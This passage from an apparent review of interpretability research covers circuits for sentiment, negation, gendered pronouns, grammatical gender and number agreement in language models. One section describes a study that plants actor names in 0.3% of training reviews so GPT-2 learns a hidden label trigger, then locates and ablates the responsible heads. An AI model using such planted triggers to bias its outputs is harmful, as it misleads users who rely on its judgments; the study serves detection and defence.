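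In two Qwen models and one Llama model, all with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the effect of good news peaked 53–66% of the way through the layers, while the effect of bad news peaked earlier, at 14–27%. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" may be easy to recognise without much context, which would fit early word-level detection in GPT-2.

But the second group of words was "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Most of these are neutral, so the score measures enthusiasm more than positive versus negative sentiment. Alternative lists with words like "unfortunately" gave average scores in the same direction, but this check didn't repeat the search for peak layers.

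The definition of the peak is also ambiguous. The peak is the layer with the maximum change in score, but bad news should lower the score, so the change should be negative. If the calculation kept the minus signs, the maximum would be the layer where bad news had the least effect, and the early peak would mean almost the opposite of what the paper concludes.

Venkatesh argues that models represent positive and negative sentiment separately, whereas Tigges and colleagues found a single direction for both. But the paper's own steering results fit a single direction better. Adding the good-news direction to neutral prompts shifted 92–100% of them towards positive words, and subtracting it shifted 70–84% towards negative ones. The separate bad-news direction had a weak effect in the Qwen models and a reversed effect in Llama.

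### How models handle "not"

Negation is a useful test of context because "not" has no sentiment of its own. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied it with 12,000 pairs of sentences about facts and abilities, such as what someone can or cannot do. They did not test opinions. Their score compares the probability of the same word t after the affirmative and negated versions:

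score = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated)

Patching in GPT-2 small pointed to heads in layers 4 to 6, especially 5.11 and 4.4. Ablating the most influential heads by setting them to zero raised the score for all five forms of negation in the test, including "never" and "can't". Ablating random heads had little effect. On xNot360, a public set of 360 more natural sentence pairs, ablating the influential heads slightly lowered the score, from 0.762 to 0.755.

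Al Mofael and colleagues treat a positive score as a failure to understand negation, which is hard to justify. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40% after "The capital of France is" and 10% after "The capital of France is not". The score is log(0.40/0.10), or about 1.39, which would count as a failure even though the model has correctly made "Paris" less likely after "not". By this standard, GPT-2 failed on all the sentences about capitals.

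If a higher score can mean a stronger response to "not", removing the heads may have improved GPT-2's handling of negation. Al Mofael and colleagues similarly suggest that the heads may favour affirmative statements. Their experiments show that these heads influence the effect of "not", but don't show whether the heads help the model handle negation.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, avoid this ambiguity by using questions that have different right answers with and without "not". After "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the answer might be "mammal", whereas "frog" would be right without "not". They wrote 162 such questions, each in four formats, and tested six open models on them.

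The first two columns of the table show how often each model preferred the right word, where guessing would give 50%. The third column shows how often adding "not" at least moved the logit difference in the right direction.

| Model | Right without "not" | Right with "not" | Shifts in the right direction | Right with "not", late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
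| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models nearly always respond to "not", but often too weakly to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention heads in later layers that promote words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "amphibian". They call these "shortcut heads" and trace them to the model's original training.

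To test this, they let each token, from a chosen layer onwards, attend only to itself and to an uninformative first token. Accuracy rose in every model (last column). These figures use whichever starting layer worked best on the same questions, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. Even with the best layer, the models got about a third of the negated questions wrong.

The remaining question is how the correct part of the computation works. A model could first promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians. Alternatively, it could construct a representation of "not amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and other alternatives. Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with construction playing the larger part:

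1. An attention head moves information about "not" to the word it negates.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries a representation of the negated phrase to the last position. In more than 80% of examples, its output promoted words that fit the phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas".
3. The same attention layers also suppress the negated concept, but less strongly.
4. Later MLP blocks amplify the representation and promote the right answer.

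This resembles the way GPT-2 small handles "hesitate" after "not". It also helps reconcile the studies of GPT-2. Middle-layer heads may pass on information about "not", as Al Mofael and colleagues report, while the effect on the answer is largest near the end of the model, where Hatua found it. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models, tasks and measures.

### Reviews with a misleading name

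A classifier can also learn to rely on words that have nothing to do with sentiment. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) deliberately created this problem by training GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. The table shows the model's accuracy on new reviews with the same names inserted.

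| Review | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A mismatched name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a mismatched name.

Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the components responsible using path patching, replacing the actor's name with a random one of the same length and gender. Head 11.2 had the largest direct effect, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. These heads attend from the last position to the name and push the model towards a label. The information they use comes mainly from MLP blocks at the name, especially the first.

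They then tested whether this circuit was sufficient. The model's accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with a random name and 63.5% with the name from the negative reviews. Copying only the circuit's activations from the second run into the first lowered accuracy to 72.1%, a little over half of the full drop. For negative reviews, the circuit reproduced 69% of the corresponding rise, and other components must account for the rest of both changes.

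The researchers turned this finding into a method for detecting misleading words. For each token i, it calculates

score(i) = Σ a_i × LD(**x**_i W)

summed over the heads that push most strongly towards a label. Here a_i is the attention that a head pays to the token from the last position, **x**_i is the token's vector and W is the transformation that the head applies to it. LD is the resulting difference between the two labels' logits. A token scores highly if the heads both attend to it and find evidence for a label there.

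The method needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME, a standard technique that explains a prediction by repeatedly altering the input. It also separated misleading names from ordinary ones more clearly than LIME did. But it shows only where the model stores the evidence, so if the model has gathered a phrase's sentiment at a comma or period, as Tigges and colleagues observed, the method would highlight the punctuation.

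Ablating the heads the method selected reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a mismatched name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. None of the three main heads is in the nine-head sentiment circuit, although the two tasks also use different prompts and answers.

In three of these studies, late attention heads promote an answer linked to a single word, even when the rest of the text supports a different one. They promote "good" when the task calls for "bad", "frog" when the prompt excludes amphibians, and a label associated with an actor's name. Zhou and colleagues found shortcuts that the models had learned in their original training, whereas Eshuijs and colleagues introduced theirs through fine-tuning (additional training on a specific task).

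### A skill in 0.01% of the parameters

Fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model, but the new skill may depend on very few of those changes. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, an older language model, by copying selected parameters from the fine-tuned model into the original one:

θ_grafted = γ × θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) × θ_original

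For each parameter, γ is 1 if the model uses the fine-tuned value and 0 if it keeps the original. γ was trained to preserve performance while selecting as few parameters as possible. This worked much better than choosing the parameters that had changed the most during fine-tuning.

On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the fully fine-tuned model was 92.3% accurate. The grafted model reached 92.4% with fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned values, or about 0.01% of the parameters. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.4% for the fully fine-tuned model and 3.1% for the grafted one. Across 13 tasks, including several unrelated to sentiment, grafting kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

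Grafting leaves the rest of the original model intact, so these parameters are not a sentiment circuit in the sense used for GPT-2. When Panigrahi and colleagues instead set the other parameters to zero, the skill disappeared even when they kept 90% of the model. The selected values therefore depend on abilities that the original model already had. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' account, in which a model represents sentiment but a particular prompt may not make full use of that representation.

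The selected parameters were also fairly specific to each task. In a model trained on eight tasks at once, the sets for different tasks hardly overlapped. The sets for two sentiment datasets overlapped slightly more than most pairs, and grafting the parameters for one improved performance on the other.

The training method partly determines how compact the skill is. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on a single task with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, they found no small set of parameters that worked well. They did find such sets when they added a penalty for moving parameters away from their original values. They also found them without the penalty when they trained the model on several tasks together, perhaps because this encourages it to keep the skills separate.

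## English pronouns: how models match he and she to a subject

Research on how language models choose between "he" and "she" began with studies of bias. Early experiments tested stereotypes about professions such as "nurse", but did not determine whether a model connects "nurse" with "she" through the same parts that connect "sister" with "she".

### From professions to pronouns

Vig and colleagues ran their "nurse" test with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, replacing each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, meaning the ratio between the two pronouns' probabilities became 113 times as large. The effect was only 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the association comes from training.

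To locate the association between a profession and a gender, they replaced individual numbers in the profession word's vector, which they call neurons, with the values from the "man" or "woman" prompt. Replacing 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as replacing all of them, and 57% of that group were in the original token vector or the first layer. Much of the association is therefore present in the word's vector before the model has done much processing.

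When Vig and colleagues copied all the neurons together, the effect was 112, while the neurons' separate effects added up to 4. They conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. Part of this amplification may come from the measure. For example, two changes that each multiply the ratio by 10 have separate effects of 9, or 18 in total, but together they multiply the ratio by 100, which is an effect of 99.

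The experiment on attention heads used a different task, in which the pronoun is already in the prompt: "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". It compared the probabilities the model gave to two continuations, "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Changing the attention weights of 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had the same effect as changing all of them. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5, and one of them, 5.10, attends from the pronoun to the person whose occupation is stereotypically associated with that gender.

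The profession experiment doesn't isolate bias, because replacing "nurse" with "man" also brings in what the model has learned about the word "man". Suppose a model had no stereotype about nurses, so the ratio of "he" to "she" after "nurse" was 1. If the ratio after "man" were still 13.1, as in the earlier example, the total effect would be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1. A search with this measure would therefore find components that connect "man" with "he" even in an unbiased model. *Beyond Patching*, a November 2026 paper on circuit search, still includes this contrast as a test case and describes it as isolating the occupation's contribution to the pronoun.

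### A circuit that runs through "is"

Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, used names instead of professions. During a weekend hackathon, they applied ACDC to 100 prompts like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small should complete with "he". According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the resulting circuit carries the name's gender to the answer in three stages:

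1. **At the name:** Head 0.4 and the first MLP block process the name's token vector. Later MLP blocks, especially those in layers 3 and 5, process it further.
2. **At "is":** Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend back to the name and bring information about it to "is". The MLP block in layer 7 then processes that information. It has more incoming connections than any other part of the circuit.
3. **At the last token:** Heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and promote the expected pronoun. The MLP blocks in layers 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on the output.

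Information about "Dave" reaches the last token through "is", although a head at the last token could have attended to the name directly. This route resembles the way GPT-2 small collects sentiment at the word "movie", and the ACDC paper describes it as early evidence of the same summarization motif. MLP blocks also matter more in this circuit than in the one for sentences about two people, which relies mostly on attention heads.

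Mathwin and colleagues checked the attention patterns on an ordinary run of the model. Head 0.4 attended to the name from the name's own position, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attended to it from a later position, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attended to "is". Path patching gave further evidence that the route through "is" matters.

The corrupted prompts, which resembled "That person is a really great friend, isn't", are a weakness because they remove the name as well as its gender. The circuit may therefore include parts that detect a name or predict that a pronoun comes next. A judge at the hackathon said that using a name of the opposite gender would have controlled for this. The judge was also unimpressed that the circuit used only about 5% of the possible combinations of head and position, since most words in the prompt probably have no bearing on the pronoun. The circuit also depends on ACDC's threshold,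 which was 0.05 in the published version.

### Fine-tuning the heads that carry gender

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) asked whether locating bias helps to reduce it. They first searched GPT-2 small for the relevant attention heads, using mediation analysis, ACDC and a learned mask they call DiffMask+. They used the same 17 templates with 299 professions, and patched only the last position.

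Five of the top ten heads were the same for all three methods. Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle of the model. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the earlier attention experiment tested which person a pronoun refers to. Patching only the last position also excludes heads that act earlier in the sentence, as heads 4.3 and 6.0 do in the circuit for names.

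They then fine-tuned different parts of the model on ordinary sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the average percentage improvement over the original model, so negative numbers mean worse performance.

| Parts fine-tuned | Predicting Wikipedia text | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Gender agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −44.2 | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
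| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Heads from mediation analysis | −16.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | −17.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and the professions prompts measure how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence or pronoun to the alternative. The last column comes from a grammar test of whether words such as "herself" match the gender of the noun they refer to.

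Fine-tuning a few heads damaged general performance much less than fine-tuning the whole model, but fine-tuning random heads did equally little damage. The benefit of choosing the right heads is clearest on CrowS-Pairs, where fine-tuning the heads chosen by DiffMask+ lowered the share of stereotypical choices from 58% to 55% (an unbiased model would score 50%). On WinoBias, the chosen heads did slightly worse than random ones. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different forms of bias, which may depend on different components.

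### GKnow's grid of cues and answers

Veloso and Schütze designed GKnow to compare stereotypes with gender that is part of a word's meaning, which none of these experiments does. Each prompt contains a cue to gender and calls for a gendered answer. The cue and the answer each come from one of five categories: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "woman" or "male", names, nouns with lexical gender, and words with stereotypical gender. A prompt counts as stereotypical if either its cue or its answer depends on a stereotype, and as factual otherwise.

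Cue and answer always belong to different categories, which leaves 20 combinations. Veloso and Schütze looked for circuits in the eight combinations where the answer is a pronoun or a gender word:

| Cue | Pronoun as answer | Gender word as answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | "She identifies as" (female) |
| Gender word | "The woman is nice, isn't" (she) | – |
| Name | "Mary is nice, isn't" (she) | "Mary identifies as" (female) |
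| Lexical noun | "The sister is nice, isn't" (she) | "The sister identifies as" (female) |
| Stereotyped word | "The nurse is nice, isn't" (she) | "The nurse identifies as" (female) |

They set the other combinations aside because the models gave the expected answers an average probability of 0.22% or less. Their experiments used 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in the full set.

The models tested were Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. Llama gave "he" an average probability of 55% after subjects stereotyped as male, but gave "she" only 15% after subjects stereotyped as female. After names, the probabilities for the two genders were almost equal (77% and 79%). Llama may therefore partly default to "he" after a profession or personality trait, in addition to any stereotype about that particular word.

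### Stereotypes and word meanings share a circuit

For each of the eight tasks, Veloso and Schütze used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 80%, testing sizes in steps of 10,000 edges. They then measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit found for one task performs another.

Veloso and Schütze report that in Llama, circuits for gender words had an average faithfulness of 77.2% on gender-word tasks and 72.9% on pronoun tasks. They conclude that circuits transfer better between tasks with the same kind of answer. Their scores for individual pairs of tasks let readers check this in both directions and for both models. The averages below include each circuit's score on its own task, and the one corresponding to their 72.9% is 71%.

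| Circuits for | Tested on | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Pronouns | 85% | 95% |
| Pronouns | Gender words | 46% | 73% |
| Gender words | Gender words | 77% | 87% |
| Gender words | Pronouns | 71% | 95% |

The conclusion holds for pronoun circuits, which did much worse on gender words, but in OLMo the gender-word circuits did better on pronouns than on gender words. This may be because gender-word circuits need more edges to reach 80% and so happen to include much of what pronouns require. Also, some gender-word prompts ask a direct question, such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:", while the pronoun prompts are ordinary sentences.

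The circuits' edges differed less between factual and stereotypical cues than between pronouns and gender words. In Llama, the pronoun circuits for lexical nouns and stereotyped words overlapped by 46% (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), while the pronoun and gender-word circuits for lexical nouns overlapped by only 14%. In OLMo, the corresponding figures were 42% and 28%.

Cross-task faithfulness shows the entanglement more directly. The table gives the range of scores when the cue changes but the kind of answer stays the same.

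| Circuit and task | Answer | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype circuit on factual tasks | Pronoun | 87–97% | 98–100% |
| Stereotype circuit on factual tasks | Gender word | 83–100% | 84–100% |
| Factual circuits on stereotype task | Pronoun | 55–75% | 84–91% |
| Factual circuits on stereotype task | Gender word | 42–71% | 62–72% |

In Llama, the circuit for predicting a gender word from a stereotype achieved complete faithfulness on prompts like "She identifies as", compared with 91% for the circuit found for those prompts. Among the factual circuits, those for lexical nouns generally did best on the stereotype tasks. Veloso and Schütze suggest this is because the lexical-noun prompts cover a wider range of subjects, from family members to religious and noble titles.

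Veloso and Schütze say the transfer works in both directions, but it is clearly stronger from stereotypes to facts. A stereotype circuit may contain most of the route from "sister" to "she", plus extra parts that associate "nurse" with a gender, which would explain the difference. If so, ablating only the extra parts might reduce bias without affecting factual gender.

Some of the overlap may come from the design of the corrupted prompts. For both "sister" and "nurse", the corrupted prompt normally contains an explicit word for the opposite gender. A search for the stereotype circuit will therefore also pick up parts of the model that process the factual gender of that word, which is the same problem as in Vig and colleagues' measure. Contrasting "nurse" with a profession stereotyped as male, such as "plumber", would better show how much the circuits for factual and stereotyped gender overlap.

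### What ablating "bias" neurons does

Veloso and Schütze's experiments on single neurons (the inner values of MLP blocks) avoid this problem because they need no corrupted prompts. Veloso and Schütze scored each neuron with integrated gradients, using zero as the baseline. They used prompts that call for a gender word after a stereotyped subject, as a developer trying to remove bias might. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

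They tested the effect on three sets of prompts:

- **GKnow:** They tested factual and stereotypical prompts separately, comparing the expected word with its opposite and a neutral word such as "they".
- **StereoSet:** This is a widely used bias benchmark, from which they took 104 sentences about gender. The model chooses between a stereotypical word, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one.
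- **DiFair:** This benchmark consists of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit. The measure is the gap between the probabilities of the likeliest masculine and feminine words. The gap should be small in the 63 sentences without any gender cue, but large in the 49 with one.

The table shows the results of ablating 50 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in Llama.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
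|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotypical: expected word preferred | 78.8% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 66.3% |
| GKnow, factual: expected word preferred | 100% | 89.6% | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| StereoSet: stereotypical word preferred | 65.4% | 60.6% | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| DiFair, no gender cue: gap | 6.5 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| DiFair, gender cue: gap | 45.6 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 26.7 |

On GKnow, the ablation reduced stereotypical answers more than factual ones, so it was partly selective. On DiFair, it showed no such selectivity in Llama, where the gap shrank by about two thirds whether or not the sentence gave a reason to expect one gender.

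Both models scored modestly better on StereoSet, choosing the stereotypical word less often and the anti-stereotypical word more often. But StereoSet can't measure the damage, because it has no sentences in which a gendered answer is correct. A model that no longer connected "sister" with "she" could get a better bias score for that reason alone. The apparent improvement is also uncertain for Llama, because the fall in the stereotypical word's probability was not statistically significant.

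The shift towards neutral words on GKnow can also look better than it is. After the ablation, Llama preferred the neutral word in 30% of stereotypical prompts, up from none. "The nurse said that they" is good English, but about half of the pronoun templates end in "isn't" or "doesn't", after which "they" is ungrammatical. The ablation also seems to weaken the prediction of pronouns in general. In OLMo, ablating only five neurons reduced the number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely next words from 308 to 130 across the stereotypical pronoun prompts, while verbs in their base form rose from 232 to 344.

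Ablating random neurons in Llama had almost no effect, which confirms that the selected ones matter. Veloso and Schütze also ablated only neurons specific to the stereotype task, the obvious way to remove bias without affecting factual gender, but this did not change which word Llama preferred on any measure. Llama's stereotyped answers thus appear to come largely from the shared neurons.

The damage depends on how the neurons are ablated, and neither zeroing them nor replacing them with their average values is reliably less damaging. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed the 50 neurons, the probability of the expected word on Llama's factual prompts fell by 12 percentage points, compared with only 3 when they used average values. In OLMo, it fell by 7 points with zeros and 33 with averages, and the 33-point fall was more than twice the fall on stereotypical prompts.

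Individual neurons help explain the entanglement. Veloso and Schütze multiplied each neuron's output vector by the matrix the model uses to compute logits, to see which words the neuron promotes or suppresses. One neuron in layer 29 of OLMo promotes "she" and "her" and suppresses "he" and "his". It is among the neurons that are important for choosing a pronoun after names, lexical nouns and stereotyped words. Setting it to zero weakens the connection to "she" from "nurse", but also from "Mary" and "sister".

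### Less destructive changes

It may still be possible to change a component more selectively when it is involved in both kinds of gender. In Chintam and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning the heads found by DiffMask+ reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs and left gender agreement intact. Fine-tuning can adjust what a head does with different inputs, whereas ablation removes its entire contribution. However, the reduction was small, and the grammar test covers only a narrow part of how a model processes gender.

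*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the model differently, splitting each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. These are trained so that only a few are necessary for any given input and the model's output stays about the same when the others are ablated, even if an adversary chooses which ones to ablate. In attention layers, a single subcomponent typically spans several heads.

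Bushnaq and colleagues used the method to study gendered possessive pronouns in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. If stereotypical and factual gender use different weights within the same head or neuron, this kind of analysis could in principle separate them. But it would first have to work on models the size of those in GKnow, which have about 100 times as many parameters.

Wrong pronouns also have sources other than stereotypes. Language models often fail on texts that mention several people who use different pronouns. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for three mechanisms in how models handle such texts: linking people to the pronouns that the text gives them, repeating the most recent pronoun, and relying on a stereotype. They found that all three affect the models' answers and are spread across the layers. A model with the stereotype removed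 could therefore still wrongly repeat the last pronoun it had read.

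## Grammatical gender in Spanish, French, Italian and other languages

The English pronoun circuits begin with a word that indicates a person's gender. In Spanish, French and Italian, every noun has a gender, including the words for tables and beds, and other words in the sentence have to match it. Researchers know much less about how transformers handle this agreement than about how they handle English pronouns. The most detailed account of gendered nouns comes from an older kind of network, and the most complete agreement circuits in these languages are for number (singular or plural).

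### What agreement requires

In French, articles, adjectives and many participles change form to match the noun. "Table" is feminine, so "the table is green" is "la table est verte", whereas the masculine "lit" (bed) takes "le" and "vert". The matching words can be far apart, as in "La table près des lits est verte" (the table near the beds is green), an example from *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024). The noun closest to the adjective is the masculine "lits", but the adjective still has to match "table". Linguists call a noun like "lits" an attractor, because it can cause a speaker or a model to make the wrong word agree.

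A model has to recall the noun's gender, retain it across any attractors and choose the matching ending. Number agreement involves similar steps, but singular and plural differ in meaning, whereas a model has to learn the gender of "table" from the words used with it.

Sukumaran and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge is in the noun's own token vector. They trained a small 12-layer transformer and a small LSTM (long short-term memory network, an older design that reads text one word at a time) on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. They created each new noun by averaging the vectors of two existing nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as "bague" (ring, feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). They then trained each model for a single step on one to ten sentences like "j'ai vu la" (I saw the) followed by the new noun, updating only the token vectors.

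After training on just one or two sentences, which showed the new noun only with an article, both models began choosing adjectives and participles that matched its gender. The rest of each network must therefore already contain a fairly general way of using the gender in a noun's vector.

However, accuracy was lower for feminine nouns than for masculine ones, even after ten sentences. In a similar task, 25 native French speakers also favoured the masculine. In the transformer, the training step also changed the vector for "le", even when it wasn't in the training sentences. Both models use the same vectors to represent input words and to predict words, so this change can affect the model's predictions directly. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that models may learn a noun's gender partly by adjusting the vectors of related words, and not purely as a property of the noun.

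### A few units in an LSTM

An LSTM carries information from one word to the next in a fixed set of values, called units. It has no attention heads to retrieve information from an earlier noun, so those units must retain the gender of "table" until the model reaches the adjective. In *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) found that tracking grammatical number over long distances depended mostly on two units.

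In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) looked for similar units for French gender. They trained eight LSTMs with 1,300 units each, removed one unit at a time and measured how often the network still preferred the right form. Some sentences tested adjectives, as in "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), where "sac" is a masculine attractor. Others tested past participles, as in "la robe est tombée" (the dress fell). The researchers also varied the number of words between the noun and the word that had to agree with it.

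They report between one and five important units in each network. Removing just one of them lowered accuracy by more than 40% in some sentences with an attractor. In the network they describe in most detail, accuracy on longer sentences and those with attractors fell to near chance. Three units stood out there:

- **Unit 1098** carries gender for both singular and plural nouns.
- **Unit 870** carries gender for plural nouns.
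- **Unit 958** tracks the structure of the sentence, and matters most when there is an attractor or a long gap.

The gender units activate at the noun and hold their values until the adjective or participle. The model uses the same units for adjectives and participles, which suggests they represent gender itself rather than a particular ending.

Removing gender units damaged agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues relate this to an earlier proposal that LSTMs treat masculine as the default, so that only feminine nouns need an explicit signal. They also suggest that the networks may spread masculine gender across more units. The accuracy scores can't distinguish these explanations, because a network that had lost all information about gender and always chose the masculine form would still score 100% on masculine nouns and 0% on feminine ones.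 A circuit search restricted to masculine nouns would have the same problem, since the default alone could produce the right answers.

Sukumaran and colleagues leave open whether transformers have similar units. A transformer needs them less because an attention head can retrieve the gender from the noun when the model reaches the adjective.

### Choosing an article before its noun

Articles pose the opposite problem because they come before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen used their "el" and "la" prompts, such as a description of an octopus ("el pulpo"), to test whether a model plans the noun in advance.

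Under their definition, a model is planning if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later and to choose earlier words that fit. Being able to read the future word from the activations isn't enough, because the model may not be using that information yet.

The experiments used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and transcoder features to examine their internals. Two English tasks have the same structure as the Spanish one. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should plan "accountant" and therefore write "an". In a sentence about dogs leaving, it should compute that one dog is left and write "is" instead of "are". The table shows how well the models did on the less common answer in each task, since they could get the more common one right by default.

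| Choice | Less common answer | Models' success with that answer | Effect of changing the planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | "an" | Above 80% at 14 billion parameters; never chosen by the two smallest models | Clear |
| is / are | "is" | 100% from 8 billion parameters; just below chance at 4 billion | Clear |
| el / la | "la" | Improves with size but never exceeds 60% | Little |

When the choice is between "a" and "an", features for the planned word in the 14-billion-parameter model activate other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied these features by five on prompts that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the planned word acts largely through intermediate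 features.

The Spanish results are much weaker. The models had few planning features on these prompts, and those that appeared often responded to the English word for the noun. A feature for "octopus" isn't enough to determine the article, because the English word has no gender. The model still has to connect the concept with "pulpo" and then with "el".

A model may also represent the planned word without using it. On the dog problems, small models computed the right number but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, a model could likewise identify the octopus but fail to use its gender in time. The evidence for planning begins at about 8 billion parameters for "is" and 14 billion for "an", but Hanna and Ameisen found no clear evidence in the Spanish task at any size they tested. They suggest that Qwen-3 has few Spanish planning features because it isn't very capable in languages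 other than English and Chinese. If so, a model with better Spanish might do better on the task.

### Pronoun gender in thirteen languages

Boguraev and colleagues tested whether a model represents gender in the same way in different languages. Their prompts begin with phrases like "Mary lied because" in English or "Maria rise perché" (Maria laughed because) in Italian, and the model predicts the next pronoun. They used DAS to learn a direction that switches the pronoun in one language, then patched along that direction in the other twelve languages.

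They repeated this at every layer and at three positions: the name, the verb and the word for "because". The score measures how much a patch raises the probability of the new pronoun relative to the original one. Two of the four models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and Tiny Aya (3.4 billion), were built to be multilingual. The other two were the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

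In all four models, the directions worked across languages, with significantly larger effects than in the random-label control or the control with other grammatical constructions. Patching worked best at the name in early layers, the verb in middle layers, and "because" in late layers. This shows roughly how gender information moves to the last position, but not which attention heads move it.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The researchers listed each language's syntactic properties and measured the distance between the lists. When this distance rose by one standard deviation, the transfer score fell by 0.46 for patches at the name, 0.32 at the verb and 0.50 at "because". Model size had no significant effect of its own, but distance had a somewhat larger effect in larger models when the patch was at the verb.

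Languages with similar grammar also tend to share tokens and related words, so it's unclear which kind of similarity matters most for transfer. Shared tokens can't fully explain it, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

In mGPT, languages whose directions worked well elsewhere also tended to respond well to directions from other languages. Boguraev and colleagues call these languages hubs. For pronoun gender, a language's hub score correlated at 0.85 with its grammatical similarity to the other languages. The researchers conclude that the amount of training data matters little, but this is less convincing for gender than for the other constructions, because the correlation between hub score and training data was 0.72 for gender, compared with 0.23 for number agreement. With only thirteen languages, the effects of grammatical similarity and training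 data are hard to separate.

These experiments concern the gender of people. The prompts use names and titles, including the Chinese equivalents of "Mr" and "Mrs". The experiments could include thirteen languages only because the task doesn't require nouns to have genders, since Chinese, Japanese and Korean have no grammatical gender. A direction that switches "lui" (he) to "lei" (she) after an Italian name might have no effect on the adjective after "tavola" (table). In Russian, the past-tense verb also agrees with the name, so the prompt includes some grammatical agreement, but the gender still comes from a person.

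### The better-known circuit for number

Number agreement provides a more complete example of what a gender circuit might look like. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied it in Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. Their English sentences had subjects like "the executive" or "the executives", followed by a clause beginning with "that", and the model had to choose between verbs like "has" and "have". They patched the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLP blocks, and traced the number through the model:

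1. In the early layers, the information is at the subject noun. Patching there changes the verb.
2. By the middle layers, "that" and the verb after it have also received information about the subject.
3. Head 7 in layer 13 writes the subject's number at the last position. Its output varies mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural ones at the other.
4. A neuron in the MLP block of the same layer reads this direction. A positive value promotes plural verbs such as "are", and a negative value promotes singular ones such as "is".
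5. The following MLP blocks add to the preference for the right verb.

The head in step 3 spreads its attention widely instead of focusing on the subject. A head in layer 17 attends to the subject and also helps the model reach the right answer, while a third head makes that answer less likely.

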